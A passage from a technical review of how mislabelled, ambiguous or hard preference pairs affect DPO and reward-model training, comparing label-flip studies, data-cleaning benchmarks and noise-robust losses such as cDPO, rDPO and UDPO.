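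Flips concentrated on one kind of content do more damage per label than random ones, as Cho and colleagues found for DPO. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, ran the fullest test of errors that depend on the pair. In their data, a pair's chance of having a wrong label depended on features such as the length of its answers. The models trained on UltraFeedback and on HH Golden, a version of Anthropic's comparisons in which the two answers come from different sources and differ widely in quality. An AI judge compared each model with its own starting model on 1,000 prompts, counting a tie as half a win. DPO's win rates were:

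| Model and data | 0% wrong | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, HH Golden | 87% | 34% | 30% | 21% | 27% |
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 67% | 60% | 56% | 65% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | – | – | 63% | – | 56% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | – | – | 46% | – | 35% |

On HH Golden, 10% wrong labels turned a large gain into severe net harm. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, that took 50%. The HH Golden model trained with 10% wrong labels still ranked 93.5% of held-out pairs correctly, so it could still tell good answers from bad ones, but it had become worse at writing good ones. Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to overfitting, which they think is more severe when the preferred and dispreferred answers come from different sources. Likelihood displacement might also contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, because training on the clean labels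 worked well.

The reverse happened with Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback. At 40% wrong labels, its ranking accuracy was 51.9%, barely better than guessing, but it still won 64% of comparisons with the starting model. Its win rate rose by eight points between 20% and 30% noise, which is too much for the random choice of 1,000 prompts to explain. Perhaps training runs differ a lot, or the model learned some habit from the wrong labels that the AI judge favored. Either way, ranking accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the text.

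With the same data and method, Mistral-7B performed worse than its starting model when 20% of the labels were wrong, while Llama-3.1-8B performed no worse than its starting model even at 40%. Xu and colleagues give no clean-label results for these two models, so something other than the wrong labels may have hurt Mistral's performance.

The training method mattered as much as the noise rate. With 10% wrong labels on HH Golden, the model trained with SimPO won only 30% of comparisons against the starting model, while models trained with three losses designed for noisy labels won 81% to 89%. The pairs that produced a bad DPO model could still produce a good model with a different loss.

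### DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO under the same noise

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) has the widest comparison of ordinary training methods. Galatolo and Beloucif tested whether 500 labelled pairs could replace 50,000. They trained a small classifier on the 500 pairs and used it to label the rest. On Anthropic's comparisons, its labels matched the original ones only about 58% to 62% of the time, so roughly 40% were wrong by that standard. They then trained five models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on these noisy labels, on the original labels and on random labels. They used DPO, IPO, KTO (which learns from single answers marked good or bad) and CPO (which doesn't need a reference model). Another language model compared the results on 500 prompts.

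With DPO, the model trained on noisy labels did worse than the one trained on the original labels at every size. With IPO, it did better in three of five cases. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that IPO tolerates noisy labels and DPO doesn't.

Their other results suggest that IPO lost little when labels got worse because good labels weren't helping it, not because it is robust. In all ten tests on UltraFeedback and Nectar, another set of chat comparisons, IPO produced a better model from coin-flip labels than from the classifier's labels, which carried real information. IPO training itself was probably harming the model in these runs, and the coin flips limited the harm because they mostly cancelled out. The setting of β may be the cause. Devanathan and colleagues saw IPO lower Zephyr-7B's MT-Bench score from 6.75 to 5.48 with clean human labels, but after they tuned β, the score reached 7.11.

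DPO lost the most compared with its own clean-label result, but it also improved on the starting model most consistently. Leaving out ties, DPO trained on the noisy labels beat the starting model at all five sizes, KTO at four, IPO at three and CPO at two.

Galatolo and Beloucif didn't compare the coin-flip models with the starting model, but an estimate is possible because the noisy-label models faced both. For the 14B model under DPO, the noisy-label version beat the starting model by 71.1% to 19.1% and the coin-flip version by 47.6% to 42.6%. The odds are 3.7 and 1.1. If the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the coin-flip version would have odds of about 3.3 against the starting model, a win rate of 77%. The same calculation for Anthropic's comparisons gives the following estimates, which aren't in the paper:

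| Model | DPO | IPO | CPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 77% | 53% | 36% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55% | 44% | 43% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54% | 53% | 46% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% | 47% | 41% | 8% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65% | 50% | 51% | 2% |

With 500 prompts per comparison, most estimates within about eight points of 50% could be even contests. All of IPO's estimates are that close to 50%, as we'd expect if coin-flip labels cancel out and leave the model near its starting point. But coin-flip labels seem to have ruined three of KTO's five models. With the classifier's labels, two of those three were slightly better than the starting model and the third was somewhat worse.

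The estimates for DPO conflict with Gao and colleagues' result, since none of the five models appears to have become worse and two seem to have improved. One possible reason is that Gao and colleagues had already fine-tuned their model on the task they tested, whereas Galatolo and Beloucif started with models fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general set of instructions. Those models may have had more to gain from an accidental change of style. The AI judge may also favor features that have little to do with quality. In a small check, human annotators compared two versions of Llama 3.2 3B trained with DPO, one on labels that were right about 60% of the time and the other on coin-flip labels. Each version won 28% of the comparisons and the rest were ties, so the annotators showed no overall preference for the model trained on the more accurate labels.

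### Why real errors may behave differently

The judge in these experiments is a model with faults. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on human comparisons from the same datasets, so it learned some of the annotators' mistakes, and a label counts as "correct" if it agrees with this judge. The same judge labelled the training pairs and scored the final answers. Clean labels therefore match the test exactly and look better than they would for a developer, whose annotators and eventual users are different people.

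Experiments that flip labels in a human dataset have another problem, because some of those labels were already wrong. If 25% were wrong, flipping a random 20% of all labels corrects some of the errors and introduces new ones, so the true noise rate becomes 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 35%. A result at "20% noise" in such a study therefore reflects a much higher noise rate than a result at 20% in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

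A single, unchanging judge also rules out preference conflicts and outdated labels, so the experiments measure only the effect of mistakes.

Real mistakes are also seldom random, and Xu and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. A developer who estimates that 30% of her labels are wrong can't assume she will see only the modest loss on Gao and colleagues' curve, because the curve applies only when errors have no common cause beyond the closeness of the two answers.

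Finally, these models are small by the standards of late 2026. Most have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest has 14 billion. Wrong labels could do either less or more harm to larger models. Stronger models tolerated more flips in Im and Li's experiment, but a larger model can memorise wrong labels more easily and has more abilities to lose. Galatolo and Beloucif's results give some evidence that larger models are harmed less. DPO on noisy labels lost to DPO on the original labels by nearly four to one for the 0.6B Qwen model, but by only about two to one for the 14B one.

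## Experiments that train on the doubtful pairs alone

Researchers can test the effect of a dataset's own mistakes, which random label flips can't show, by keeping the annotators' labels. They sort the dataset by how doubtful each label is, cut it into slices, train a separate model on each slice, and compare the results with the starting model. If doubtful labels only waste computing time, a model trained only on them should perform about as well as the starting model. If it performs worse, the labels are harmful, and there are no clean pairs to mask the effect.

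Training on the doubtful pairs alone tests whether they do net harm, but adding them to the other pairs can have a different effect. In Gopalan and colleagues' three-answer example, ten clean pairs did harm by themselves, and adding coin-flip pairs reduced the damage. A slice study therefore also needs one run on the remaining pairs and another on the whole dataset. The sorting rule also matters, because nobody has a list of the wrong labels. Researchers in each study rank pairs by something they can compute, and different rankings pick out different pairs.

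### Ten reward models vote

The clearest results for separate slices of the data come from reward models. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used about 170,000 comparisons from Anthropic and held back a tenth of them for validation. They trained ten reward models from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the same pairs, shuffled differently each time. For each pair, they averaged the ten score gaps between the preferred and the dispreferred answer and called the result the preference strength. A negative strength means that the models on average scored the dispreferred answer higher, even though all ten trained on the opposite label. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative strength.

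In one pair, with a strength of 0.0027, a user wanted help with an outdoor running routine, and both answers asked what kind he had in mind. In another, with a strength of 9.16, the preferred answer refused to give a singer's home address and the other answer supplied one.

Wang and colleagues split the training data into ten slices by preference strength, trained a new reward model on each, and measured how often it ranked the validation pairs correctly. Models trained on either of the two lowest slices scored below 50%. Those trained on the next two scored about 50%, and the rest did clearly better. Random guessing would score 50%, so a model at that level has learned nothing useful from its slice, and a model below it has learned to prefer the worse answer.

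They then reversed every label in the two lowest slices and trained again. Accuracy improved, as the theory of random flips predicts, so these slices contained useful information, but their original labels were wrong more often than right.

Wang and colleagues sorted the validation pairs by preference strength into groups of 500 and, as a check, had GPT-4 label them. The last column of the next table isn't in the paper. It applies the (1 − 2ε)² rule from the theory of random flips, assuming GPT-4's labels are correct.

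| Group of 500 validation pairs | Original labels that match GPT-4's | Worth of 10,000 such pairs, in clean pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest strength | 16.4% | 4,500, pointing the wrong way |
| Strength near zero | 54.4% | 80 |
| Highest strength | 95.6% | 8,300 |

A reward model trained on pairs like those in the middle group could hardly do better than chance, while one trained on pairs like those in the lowest group would learn the wrong ranking quite efficiently. Each group holds only about 3% of the validation pairs, so the lowest fifth of the training data is probably less extreme than the top row.

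These results support the view that wrong labels harm the model, while ambiguous ones are merely unhelpful. Wang and colleagues also trained on gradually larger sets, starting with the lowest-strength pairs, and needed many good pairs to overcome the effect of the wrong ones. But training on the highest-strength slice alone didn't give the best model, because the training loss quickly fell to nearly zero and the model learned superficial patterns.

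The sorting itself explains part of the below-chance result. The lowest slices hold the pairs whose labels contradict what the ten models learned from the dataset as a whole. A model trained on those pairs alone is bound to disagree with most labels in a validation set from the same source. GPT-4's labels didn't come from the dataset, so they are better evidence that the original labels were mistaken.

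But some of the labels may reflect a preference conflict instead. Anthropic's data mixes helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and a reward model that has mostly learned to favour the safer answer can score the more helpful one lower, which makes a label that rightly favours the helpful answer look wrong. Reversing such a label would sacrifice helpfulness for harmlessness.

The experiment also can't show what ambiguous pairs do to a language model, which has other abilities to lose.

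### Labels that other criteria contradict

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, trained language models on slices sorted by conflict between criteria. Each pair in their data has a label under one criterion only, such as honesty. They train a small reward model to judge every criterion, with a different instruction for each, and use it to score the pair under the criteria that didn't supply its label. The preference divergence, or PD, is

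PD = −(sum of the score gaps under the other criteria),

where each gap is the preferred answer's score minus the dispreferred one's, rescaled and cut off so that it lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose an annotator chose answer A over answer B for honesty. A's estimated scores minus B's are −0.8 for helpfulness, −0.5 for instruction following and +0.2 for truthfulness. These add up to −1.1, so PD is 1.1. A positive PD means that the rejected answer has the higher estimated total on the other criteria.

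PD comes from a version of the DPO loss that aims at the average of all the criteria,

−log σ(κ × margin + PD),

where κ is the number of criteria and the margin is DPO's implicit score gap. At the first step, when ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5, a pair with a PD of 2 gets 0.12 and one with a PD of −2 gets 0.88. Zhang and colleagues mostly use PD to choose pairs and then train on them with ordinary DPO.

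One of their tests used an application at Taobao Live, Alibaba's live-stream shopping service, in which a model writes sales scripts for hosts. A large Qwen model labelled 30,000 pairs, each for truthfulness, relevance, expressiveness or style. A judge then compared every trained model with the starting model. The score is one plus the share of wins minus the share of losses, so a score of 1 means wins and losses are equal. Half the score is the win rate, with each tie counted as half a win.

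| Pairs used for training | 30% of the data | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest PD (most conflict) | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Middle PD | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.37 |
| Random | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.32 |
| Lowest PD (most agreement) | 1.43 | 1.45 | 1.53 |

Training on the most conflicting 30% of pairs made the model much worse overall, with a win rate of only 24% against the starting model. Training on a random 30% improved the model, so the small amount of data wasn't the cause. Expanding the slice to half of the data added pairs that conflicted less, and most of the damage disappeared.

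The highest-PD and lowest-PD halves together make up the whole dataset, so the last column also shows the marginal value of the highest-PD half. Training on the lowest-PD half alone gave a score of 1.53, and adding the other half lowered the score to 1.33. A developer who trained only on the full dataset would have seen a clear improvement over the starting model and had no reason to suspect that half of her pairs were lowering the score.

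Training on the middle pairs alone produced a model as good as the one trained on everything. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' finding about ambiguous pairs, since a middling PD doesn't mean the two answers are close. The label may be clear under its own criterion while the other criteria disagree about which answer is better.

Zhang and colleagues also made three versions of UltraFeedback with the same pairs but different mixes of criteria supplying the labels, so that 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels contradicted the overall preference. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the highest-PD slices of each version. The scores below come from comparisons with a model trained with DPO on the overall labels. The starting model scores 0.64, so anything lower suggests net harm.

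| Labels that contradict the overall preference | Highest-PD 20% | Highest-PD 30% | Highest-PD 40% | Highest-PD 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 30% | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

Models trained on every slice got worse as more labels contradicted the overall preference, but those labels can't be the only cause of the poor results. In the first row, they make up 10% of the dataset, so they can fill at most a third of the 30% slice. If the errors were random, training on labels that are right at least two-thirds of the time should have improved the model, but the trained model scored no better than the starting model. High-PD pairs must have some other drawback, such as small quality gaps or a bias in answer length.

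When Zhang and colleagues trained on the full dataset, more conflict lowered the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.1% in the 10% version to 16.4% in the 30% version. The starting model scored 14.0%, so training on the 30% version still helped, but much less. Both versions had the same pairs and answers, so the labels must have caused the difference, apart from chance variation between runs.

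With 10% conflict, training on a random 30% of the data gave a win rate of 19.6%, lower than the full dataset's. With 30% conflict, a random 30% gave 18.8%, higher than the full dataset's. A random sample contains the same mix of labels, so at 30% conflict, more data of the same kind made the model worse. In theory, random flips shouldn't have this effect. The conflicts may have been systematic, or the model may have fitted more of the mistakes during the longer run on the full dataset. Zhang and colleagues give no error bars for these win rates, so chance may also have played a part.

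### Pairs that are hard to learn

A label can look doubtful because the pair is difficult. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that even correct labels can make a model worse if it isn't capable enough to learn from them.

They first recorded when a model learned each of 300 held-out pairs, meaning the training step after which it always ranked the response labelled as better above the other by a clear margin. The order was similar in 40 runs with four models and different training data. Tracking this for a whole dataset would take a lot of computation, so they used validation loss instead. They split the dataset in half at random, trained a model with DPO on each half, and computed the DPO loss of each pair under the model that hadn't trained on it. They did this for three different splits and averaged each pair's three losses. Validation loss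 agreed closely with the learning step, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.93.

Gao and colleagues then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, starting with the easiest pairs and ending with the hardest. They used a reward model to compare the results with GPT-4 Turbo's answers. Training on the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%. Models trained on only the easiest half, in random order, did about as well as the sorted runs did before reaching the hard pairs, so leaving those pairs out mattered more than the order. Because Gao and colleagues never trained on the hard pairs alone, the experiment is closer to a test of what those pairs add after easier ones than of whether they make a model worse than it was before any preference training.

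To check whether wrong labels were to blame, the researchers reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in Argilla-7K, a small, good-quality dataset. Performance still dropped. Larger models could use more of the dataset. The win rate peaked when a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on 64% of the pairs, a 7B model on 71% and a 14B model on 81%. The researchers conclude that the hardest pairs exceed a model's capacity and aren't necessarily mislabelled.

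The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because validation loss can't distinguish a hard pair from a mislabelled one. If a model ranks a pair as labelled with a margin of 2, the loss is 0.13. If it ranks the pair the other way with the same margin, the loss is 2.13, whether the model or the label is wrong.

Reversing 40% of the labels is also too coarse a test. If the hardest 10% of pairs were mostly mislabelled and the next 30% mostly correct, the reversal would fix most of the labels in the first group but make most of those in the second wrong. The paper's examples fit this pattern. Pairs near the 60th percentile of difficulty are labelled correctly but require skills such as adding very large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino. In one of the three hardest pairs, the question is whether a text implies that World Cup tickets cost money, and a gushing, rambling response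 is labelled better than the plain answer "Yes."

The three easiest pairs in the same dataset have rejected answers in a similar style, full of giggles and bouncing. A model trained on this data presumably learns to avoid this style, and so has a high loss on the few pairs where the preferred answer uses it. Some of the "hardest" pairs are therefore easy pairs with the wrong label. Gao and colleagues describe the most difficult examples as likely to be mislabelled, conceptually complex, or unlike the rest of the data.

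The effect of model size is also inconclusive. Larger models may use more of the data because they understand harder pairs, or because they tolerate more wrong labels, as stronger models did in Im and Li's experiment.

Gao and colleagues' method, Selective DPO, trains only on the easiest part of the data, usually half. With Mistral-7B, it raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 15.1% to 27.1%. But accuracy on GSM8K, the mathematics test, fell from 30.4% with DPO to 14.5%. Keeping the easiest 60% of the data raised accuracy to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the missing mathematics pairs and partly to the model giving correct answers in the wrong format. If the first explanation is right, some pairs that lowered the chat win rate were helping the model to do arithmetic.

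### Close answers and weak answers

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* measures a pair's difficulty by the gap between its two answers' ratings. In one test, the researchers drew 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs from each of three ranges of this gap and trained Llama-3-8B on each set with DPO. The win rate fell as the gap narrowed, with or without a correction for length. This fits the view that models learn less from close pairs, but a smaller gain doesn't show that training on those pairs made the model worse.

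The researchers then asked whether the close pairs were useless or whether DPO was the wrong way to use them. They first trained the model with DPO on the pairs with larger gaps. For the 7,387 closest pairs, they compared continuing with DPO, stopping, and switching to SFT on the preferred answers. SFT gave the best length-corrected win rate, with little loss in the uncorrected one. They call the combination of DPO and SFT MixDPO, and attribute its result to SFT avoiding the likelihood displacement that DPO causes on similar answers.

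| Training of Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% |
| MixDPO, SFT on the 7,387 closest pairs | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| MixDPO, SFT on about half of the pairs | 3.8% | 2.6% |

On Arena-Hard, however, MixDPO did worse than DPO: it won 16.6% of comparisons, while DPO won 20.4%. The benefit also disappears quickly when SFT replaces DPO on too many pairs. In the last row, the uncorrected win rate is well below the starting model's.

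These results don't show that the labels on close pairs were informative. SFT doesn't use the dispreferred answer, so the gain may have come from imitating a good text. If the two answers are nearly equal in quality, imitating the dispreferred one might have worked just as well. The paper doesn't report a comparison between training on the preferred answers and training on the dispreferred ones, which would show whether the labels contributed anything.

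MixDPO also only partly answers Gao and colleagues, because selecting pairs by small rating gap gives different pairs from selecting them by high validation loss. Gao and colleagues compared the two measures and found that the rating gaps of easy and difficult pairs overlapped heavily. Both papers still show that a pair's value depends on the model and the training method as well as on its label.

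*The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, a 2025 paper by Geng, Ivison and colleagues, separates the effect of answer quality from the effect of the gap in quality between paired answers. The researchers paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, treated the larger model's answer as preferred, and used the pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter model. The trained model matched Tülu 3, an open model trained from the same base using much stronger models' judgments. In controlled experiments, preference training on weak answers helped even where SFT on the same answers made the model worse.

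Low quality alone therefore doesn't make a pair harmful. DPO can learn from two mediocre answers if the preferred one is better often enough. SFT needs a preferred answer that is worth copying, whatever the other answer is like. This may be why SFT worked better on UltraFeedback's close pairs, some of which contain two good answers, while preference training worked better on the weak pairs.

### Telling the explanations apart

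A harmful slice may owe its effect to wrong labels, to difficulty, to poor answers or to length. These explanations make different predictions about what should happen when a researcher changes one thing about the slice:

| Suspected cause | Prediction if the labels are reversed | A further test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | The slice becomes useful | Correct the labels and leave the answers unchanged |
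| Answers too close to call | Little changes | Replace the labels with coin flips, which should also change little |
| Pairs too difficult | The slice doesn't become useful | Train a more capable model on the same slice |
| Both answers poor | The slice doesn't become useful | Replace both answers with better ones and keep a similar gap |
| Bias in length | The model's answers become longer or shorter | Match the slices on which answer is longer and by how much |

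Reversing the labels works best on narrow slices of the data, because a block of 40% can mix several causes. Wang and colleagues reversed a tenth of the data at a time and could see that the lowest slices were mostly mislabeled. Zhang and colleagues' three versions of UltraFeedback come closest to the ideal test for wrong labels, because they differ only in their labels.

Length is the hardest explanation to rule out, because it can affect both the sorting and the evaluation. Zhang and colleagues found that, without a correction, their small reward models selected many pairs in which the preferred answer was much longer. Sorting by a reward model's scores can therefore partly mean sorting by length. If Wang and colleagues' ten models had the same bias, the lowest slices would contain too many pairs in which annotators had rightly chosen the shorter answer. A new reward model trained on those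 slices would learn to prefer shorter answers, and could score below chance even if every label were correct. Length is unlikely to explain the whole result, because GPT-4 disagreed with the labels, though GPT-4 may favour longer answers too.

Length may also explain part of Selective DPO's success, because the method tends to produce longer answers, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. In the rerun in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Selective DPO's win rate was nearly double DPO's before correcting for length, but slightly lower than DPO's after. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its corrected win rate was 3.3%, against 19.5% for DPO. Gao and colleagues' tests still showed a gain after correction, from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. The two papers used different judges, so the disagreement could come from the evaluation, the training settings or both. The 9.4% loss that Gao and colleagues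 attribute to difficult pairs comes from a win rate that wasn't corrected for length, so some of it may reflect shorter answers rather than worse ones.

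## Experiments that remove, relabel or down-weight doubtful pairs

A developer who distrusts some of her preference pairs is more likely to discard them, reverse their labels or give them less weight, and then check whether the model improves, than to train on them alone. If a model trained without the doubtful pairs beats one trained on all the pairs, adding the doubtful pairs to the rest did harm, at least for that model and training method.

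This comparison doesn't establish what caused the improvement, because with one pass through the data, fewer pairs also mean fewer training steps. At 64 pairs per step, Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons take about 2,500 steps, while a subset of 6,000 takes 94. If the model trained on the full set went past its best point, discarding pairs at random would have helped too. To rule this out, a researcher can train on a random subset of the same size, as Zhang and colleagues did when they sorted pairs by preference divergence, or train both models for the same number of steps.

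A filter can also change how long the model's answers are, and many judges give long answers higher scores. If the filter favours the same kinds of answers as the judge, filtering makes the training data more like the test, and the model scores higher even if the discarded labels were right.

### Thirteen ways to clean four datasets

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Some methods remove pairs whose labels differ from GPT-4o's, or reverse those labels. Others use eight reward models trained on the dataset itself, or take a vote among six public reward models. A few ignore the labels and select pairs by their prompts. After each cleaning, Yeh and Li trained Llama-3-8B on the preferred answers with SFT, then ran one pass of DPO at β = 0.1. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the trained model's answers.

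| Treatment | Anthropic's comparisons | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove labels most of the six models reject | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse those labels | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove labels all six reject | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Reverse those labels | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

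Removal by majority vote gave the highest average reward of any method on all four datasets. But across the 52 combinations of 13 methods and four datasets, the cleaned data gave a lower reward than the original data in 30. Several methods need a cut-off, and for those Yeh and Li reported only the best of four cut-offs. Reversing labels raised the reward in only 3 of 20 cases.

Some of these differences are probably chance. On HelpSteer2, a small dataset of about 8,700 training pairs, discarding the 10% of pairs with the lowest reward gap cut the reward from 6.51 to 5.66, but discarding 20% gave 6.53. The gains from majority removal on Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF are larger than this swing. Yeh and Li repeated the test with seven other training algorithms and four other base models, for 12 setups in all. Majority removal raised the reward in all 12 on Anthropic's data and in 11 on PKU-SafeRLHF.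 It also raised the reward in 10 on UltraFeedback and 8 on HelpSteer2, mostly by small amounts.

The method in the last row of the table ignores the labels and keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags. On Anthropic's data that leaves less than 4% of the pairs, and so fewer training steps, yet the reward rose from 6.00 to 6.72. A similar method that selects for variety reached 6.77. Shorter training or better prompts could therefore explain much of the gain from discarding pairs. Majority removal reached 7.29, and the extra half point is better evidence that the discarded labels mattered. Yeh and Li didn't train on a random subset, which would have separated the effect of the prompts from the effect of fewer steps.

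They also redid SFT on each cleaned dataset, so the models started DPO from different points. Some of the benefit may come from removing poor answers from the SFT data rather than from DPO.

Shared preferences between the filtering models and the judge seem a weaker explanation. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, which wasn't part of the six-model vote, the model trained after majority removal won or tied 70.5% of 200 comparisons on Anthropic's data and 77% on PKU-SafeRLHF. Ties count in the cleaned model's favour, so a rate of 50% would mean that it lost more often than it won. When GPT-4o did both the filtering and the judging, the rate was only 49% on Anthropic's data and 47% on HelpSteer2, so using the same model for both jobs didn't guarantee a good result. Length remains a possible explanation, because GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail and the scores aren't corrected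 for length.

The evidence that cleaning helps on UltraFeedback is weak. Yeh and Li rescored all the models with two more reward models, and on one of these, no model trained on a cleaned version of the dataset scored higher than the model trained on the original.

### How cleaning can do harm

PKU-SafeRLHF consists largely of answers to harmful prompts, labelled for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Discarding the labels that most of the six models rejected raised the reward to 8.48, and reversing the same labels halved it. Yeh and Li argue that reversal fixes a bad pair only when the annotator picked the wrong answer. They read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions with no product data. The answers were generic or made up, and the model would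 have learned little from either label. Other flagged pairs had correct labels, which reversal made wrong.

Discarding doubtful pairs can be better than reversing their labels, even when most of those labels are wrong. Suppose 60% of the doubtful labels are wrong for the developer with 45,000 trusted pairs and 15,000 doubtful ones. If she reverses all 15,000, 40% of them will still be wrong, and by the earlier calculation her dataset will be as useful as 38,400 clean pairs. Discarding them would leave her with 45,000. In her case, reversing is better only if more than about 73% of the doubtful labels are wrong. Reversing a label also changes which answer SFT imitates, because the answer that annotators rejected becomes the preferred one.

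The result for unanimous votes is harder to explain. The labels that all six models reject should be the most likely to be wrong, and majority removal discards them too. Yet removing only these labels cut the reward on PKU-SafeRLHF from 6.32 to 3.27. Both extra reward models also scored the resulting model well below the one trained on uncleaned data, although GPT-4o judged that it won or tied 52.5% of comparisons. The three failed treatments on this dataset ended with rewards within 0.1 of each other, which suggests a common cause. Partial cleaning may have upset the balance between helpful and harmless labels, making the model refuse too rarely or too often, but Yeh and Li didn't test this.

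Filtering with a single judge also works poorly when both answers are harmful. GPT-4o still had to choose one, so it kept about half of these pairs by chance. The six reward models tended to disagree about such pairs, which made removal more likely. Yeh and Li warn that automatic cleaning may remove minority viewpoints.

### Selecting or weighting pairs by a model's confidence

Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, computed each answer's average log-probability per token under the reference model. They kept a pair if the two averages differed by more than a threshold, whichever answer was more likely, without checking which answer was better. In UltraFeedback, pairs with a large gap also tended to have a larger difference between GPT-4's quality scores for the two answers.

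With Llama-3-8B, training on 31% of the pairs gave an MT-Bench score of 7.80, compared with 7.40 for the full dataset and about 6.55 for the starting model. With Mistral-7B, training on 70% of the pairs gave 7.13, compared with 6.96 for the full dataset. Training on only 21% gave 6.99, so by this measure the other 79% added almost nothing. Training on every pair still clearly improved the starting model, so none of these runs showed net harm.

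Dropping pairs may have helped more by limiting how far the model moved from its starting point than by making the preferences clearer. Diwan and colleagues used β = 0.01, which lets the model move very far. At β = 0.1, which keeps it closer, the gain shrank to about 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and disappeared for Llama-3-8B. They didn't compare against a random subset either, and they found no single threshold that was best for every model. Chen and colleagues dropped pairs with a small gap in total log-probability before running DPO and saw almost no change in win rate.

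Discarding is a crude choice, since a doubtful pair may still hold some information. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, kept all of the pairs they trained on and weighted them. They trained a small reward model on 30% of the human labels and used it to relabel the remaining pairs. Each relabelled pair got the weight

2σ(score gap) − 1,

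which is 0 when the small model scores both answers equally and close to 1 when it is sure. They then trained a larger model on these pairs with weighted DPO.

| Data for Qwen2.5-7B | DPO on all human labels | DPO on the most confident 30% | Weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 65.7% | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 58.5% | 58.7% | 70.8% |
| Anthropic, both | 72.7% | 71.3% | 75.2% |

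The figures are the share of prompts on which a reward model preferred the trained model's answer to the one from its SFT model. Weighting beat filtering on every dataset, with cut-offs of 30% and 40%, and also did so with a smaller model, OPT-1.3B. So the less confident pairs had some value once their weight was low enough, as the calculation for the developer's doubtful pairs predicts.

The comparison with human labels is less clear because the labels and the weights both changed. Afzali and colleagues tested other weights on the same machine labels. A flatter scheme, with weights between 0.5 and 1, averaged 69.4% on the three datasets, and the steeper one averaged 72.7%, so the weights made a difference. The small model's labels matched the human ones only about 63% of the time on the combined data. If training on them works better than training on human labels, one reason may be that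 the small model and the reward model used as judge score answers similarly. The baselines also differ, because Afzali and colleagues trained each SFT model on the answers that its own set of labels marked as better. They ran each setting once.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Other researchers keep the pairs and the labels but change the loss. With m again as the margin, now measured in favour of the labelled answer, DPO's loss is −log σ(m). The simplest change is label smoothing, known as conservative DPO or cDPO:

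−(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m).

Label smoothing treats each label as if a share ε of voters had chosen the other answer. For a single label, the loss is lowest when the margin m is ln((1 − ε)/ε), so the margin no longer grows without limit. This protects the model less than it seems to. At ε = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the best margin is 1.39, which still raises the odds of the labelled answer about a millionfold.

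Smoothing also adds to the distortion that random flips cause. Randomly flipping 30% of the labels shrinks a 90% preference to 66%, and cDPO at ε = 0.3 then shrinks it to 56%. Correcting for the flips would restore it to 90%.

The loss that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proposed, now known as rDPO, makes that correction by subtracting the second term instead of adding it:

[−(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

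Averaging this loss over a correct label with probability 1 − ε and a flipped one with probability ε cancels the terms in log σ(−m) and leaves −log σ(m), the loss for a clean label. The cancellation needs many similar pairs. On a single pair the loss has no lower limit, so if no other pair contradicts a wrong label, training keeps widening the margin in its favour, however large the margin gets.

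Wang and colleagues, whose 2026 paper showed how to recover the clean score gap, built the flips into the predicted label. Apart from a constant, their UDPO loss is

−log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)].

The value in brackets never falls below ε, which limits how much loss a wrong label can cause.

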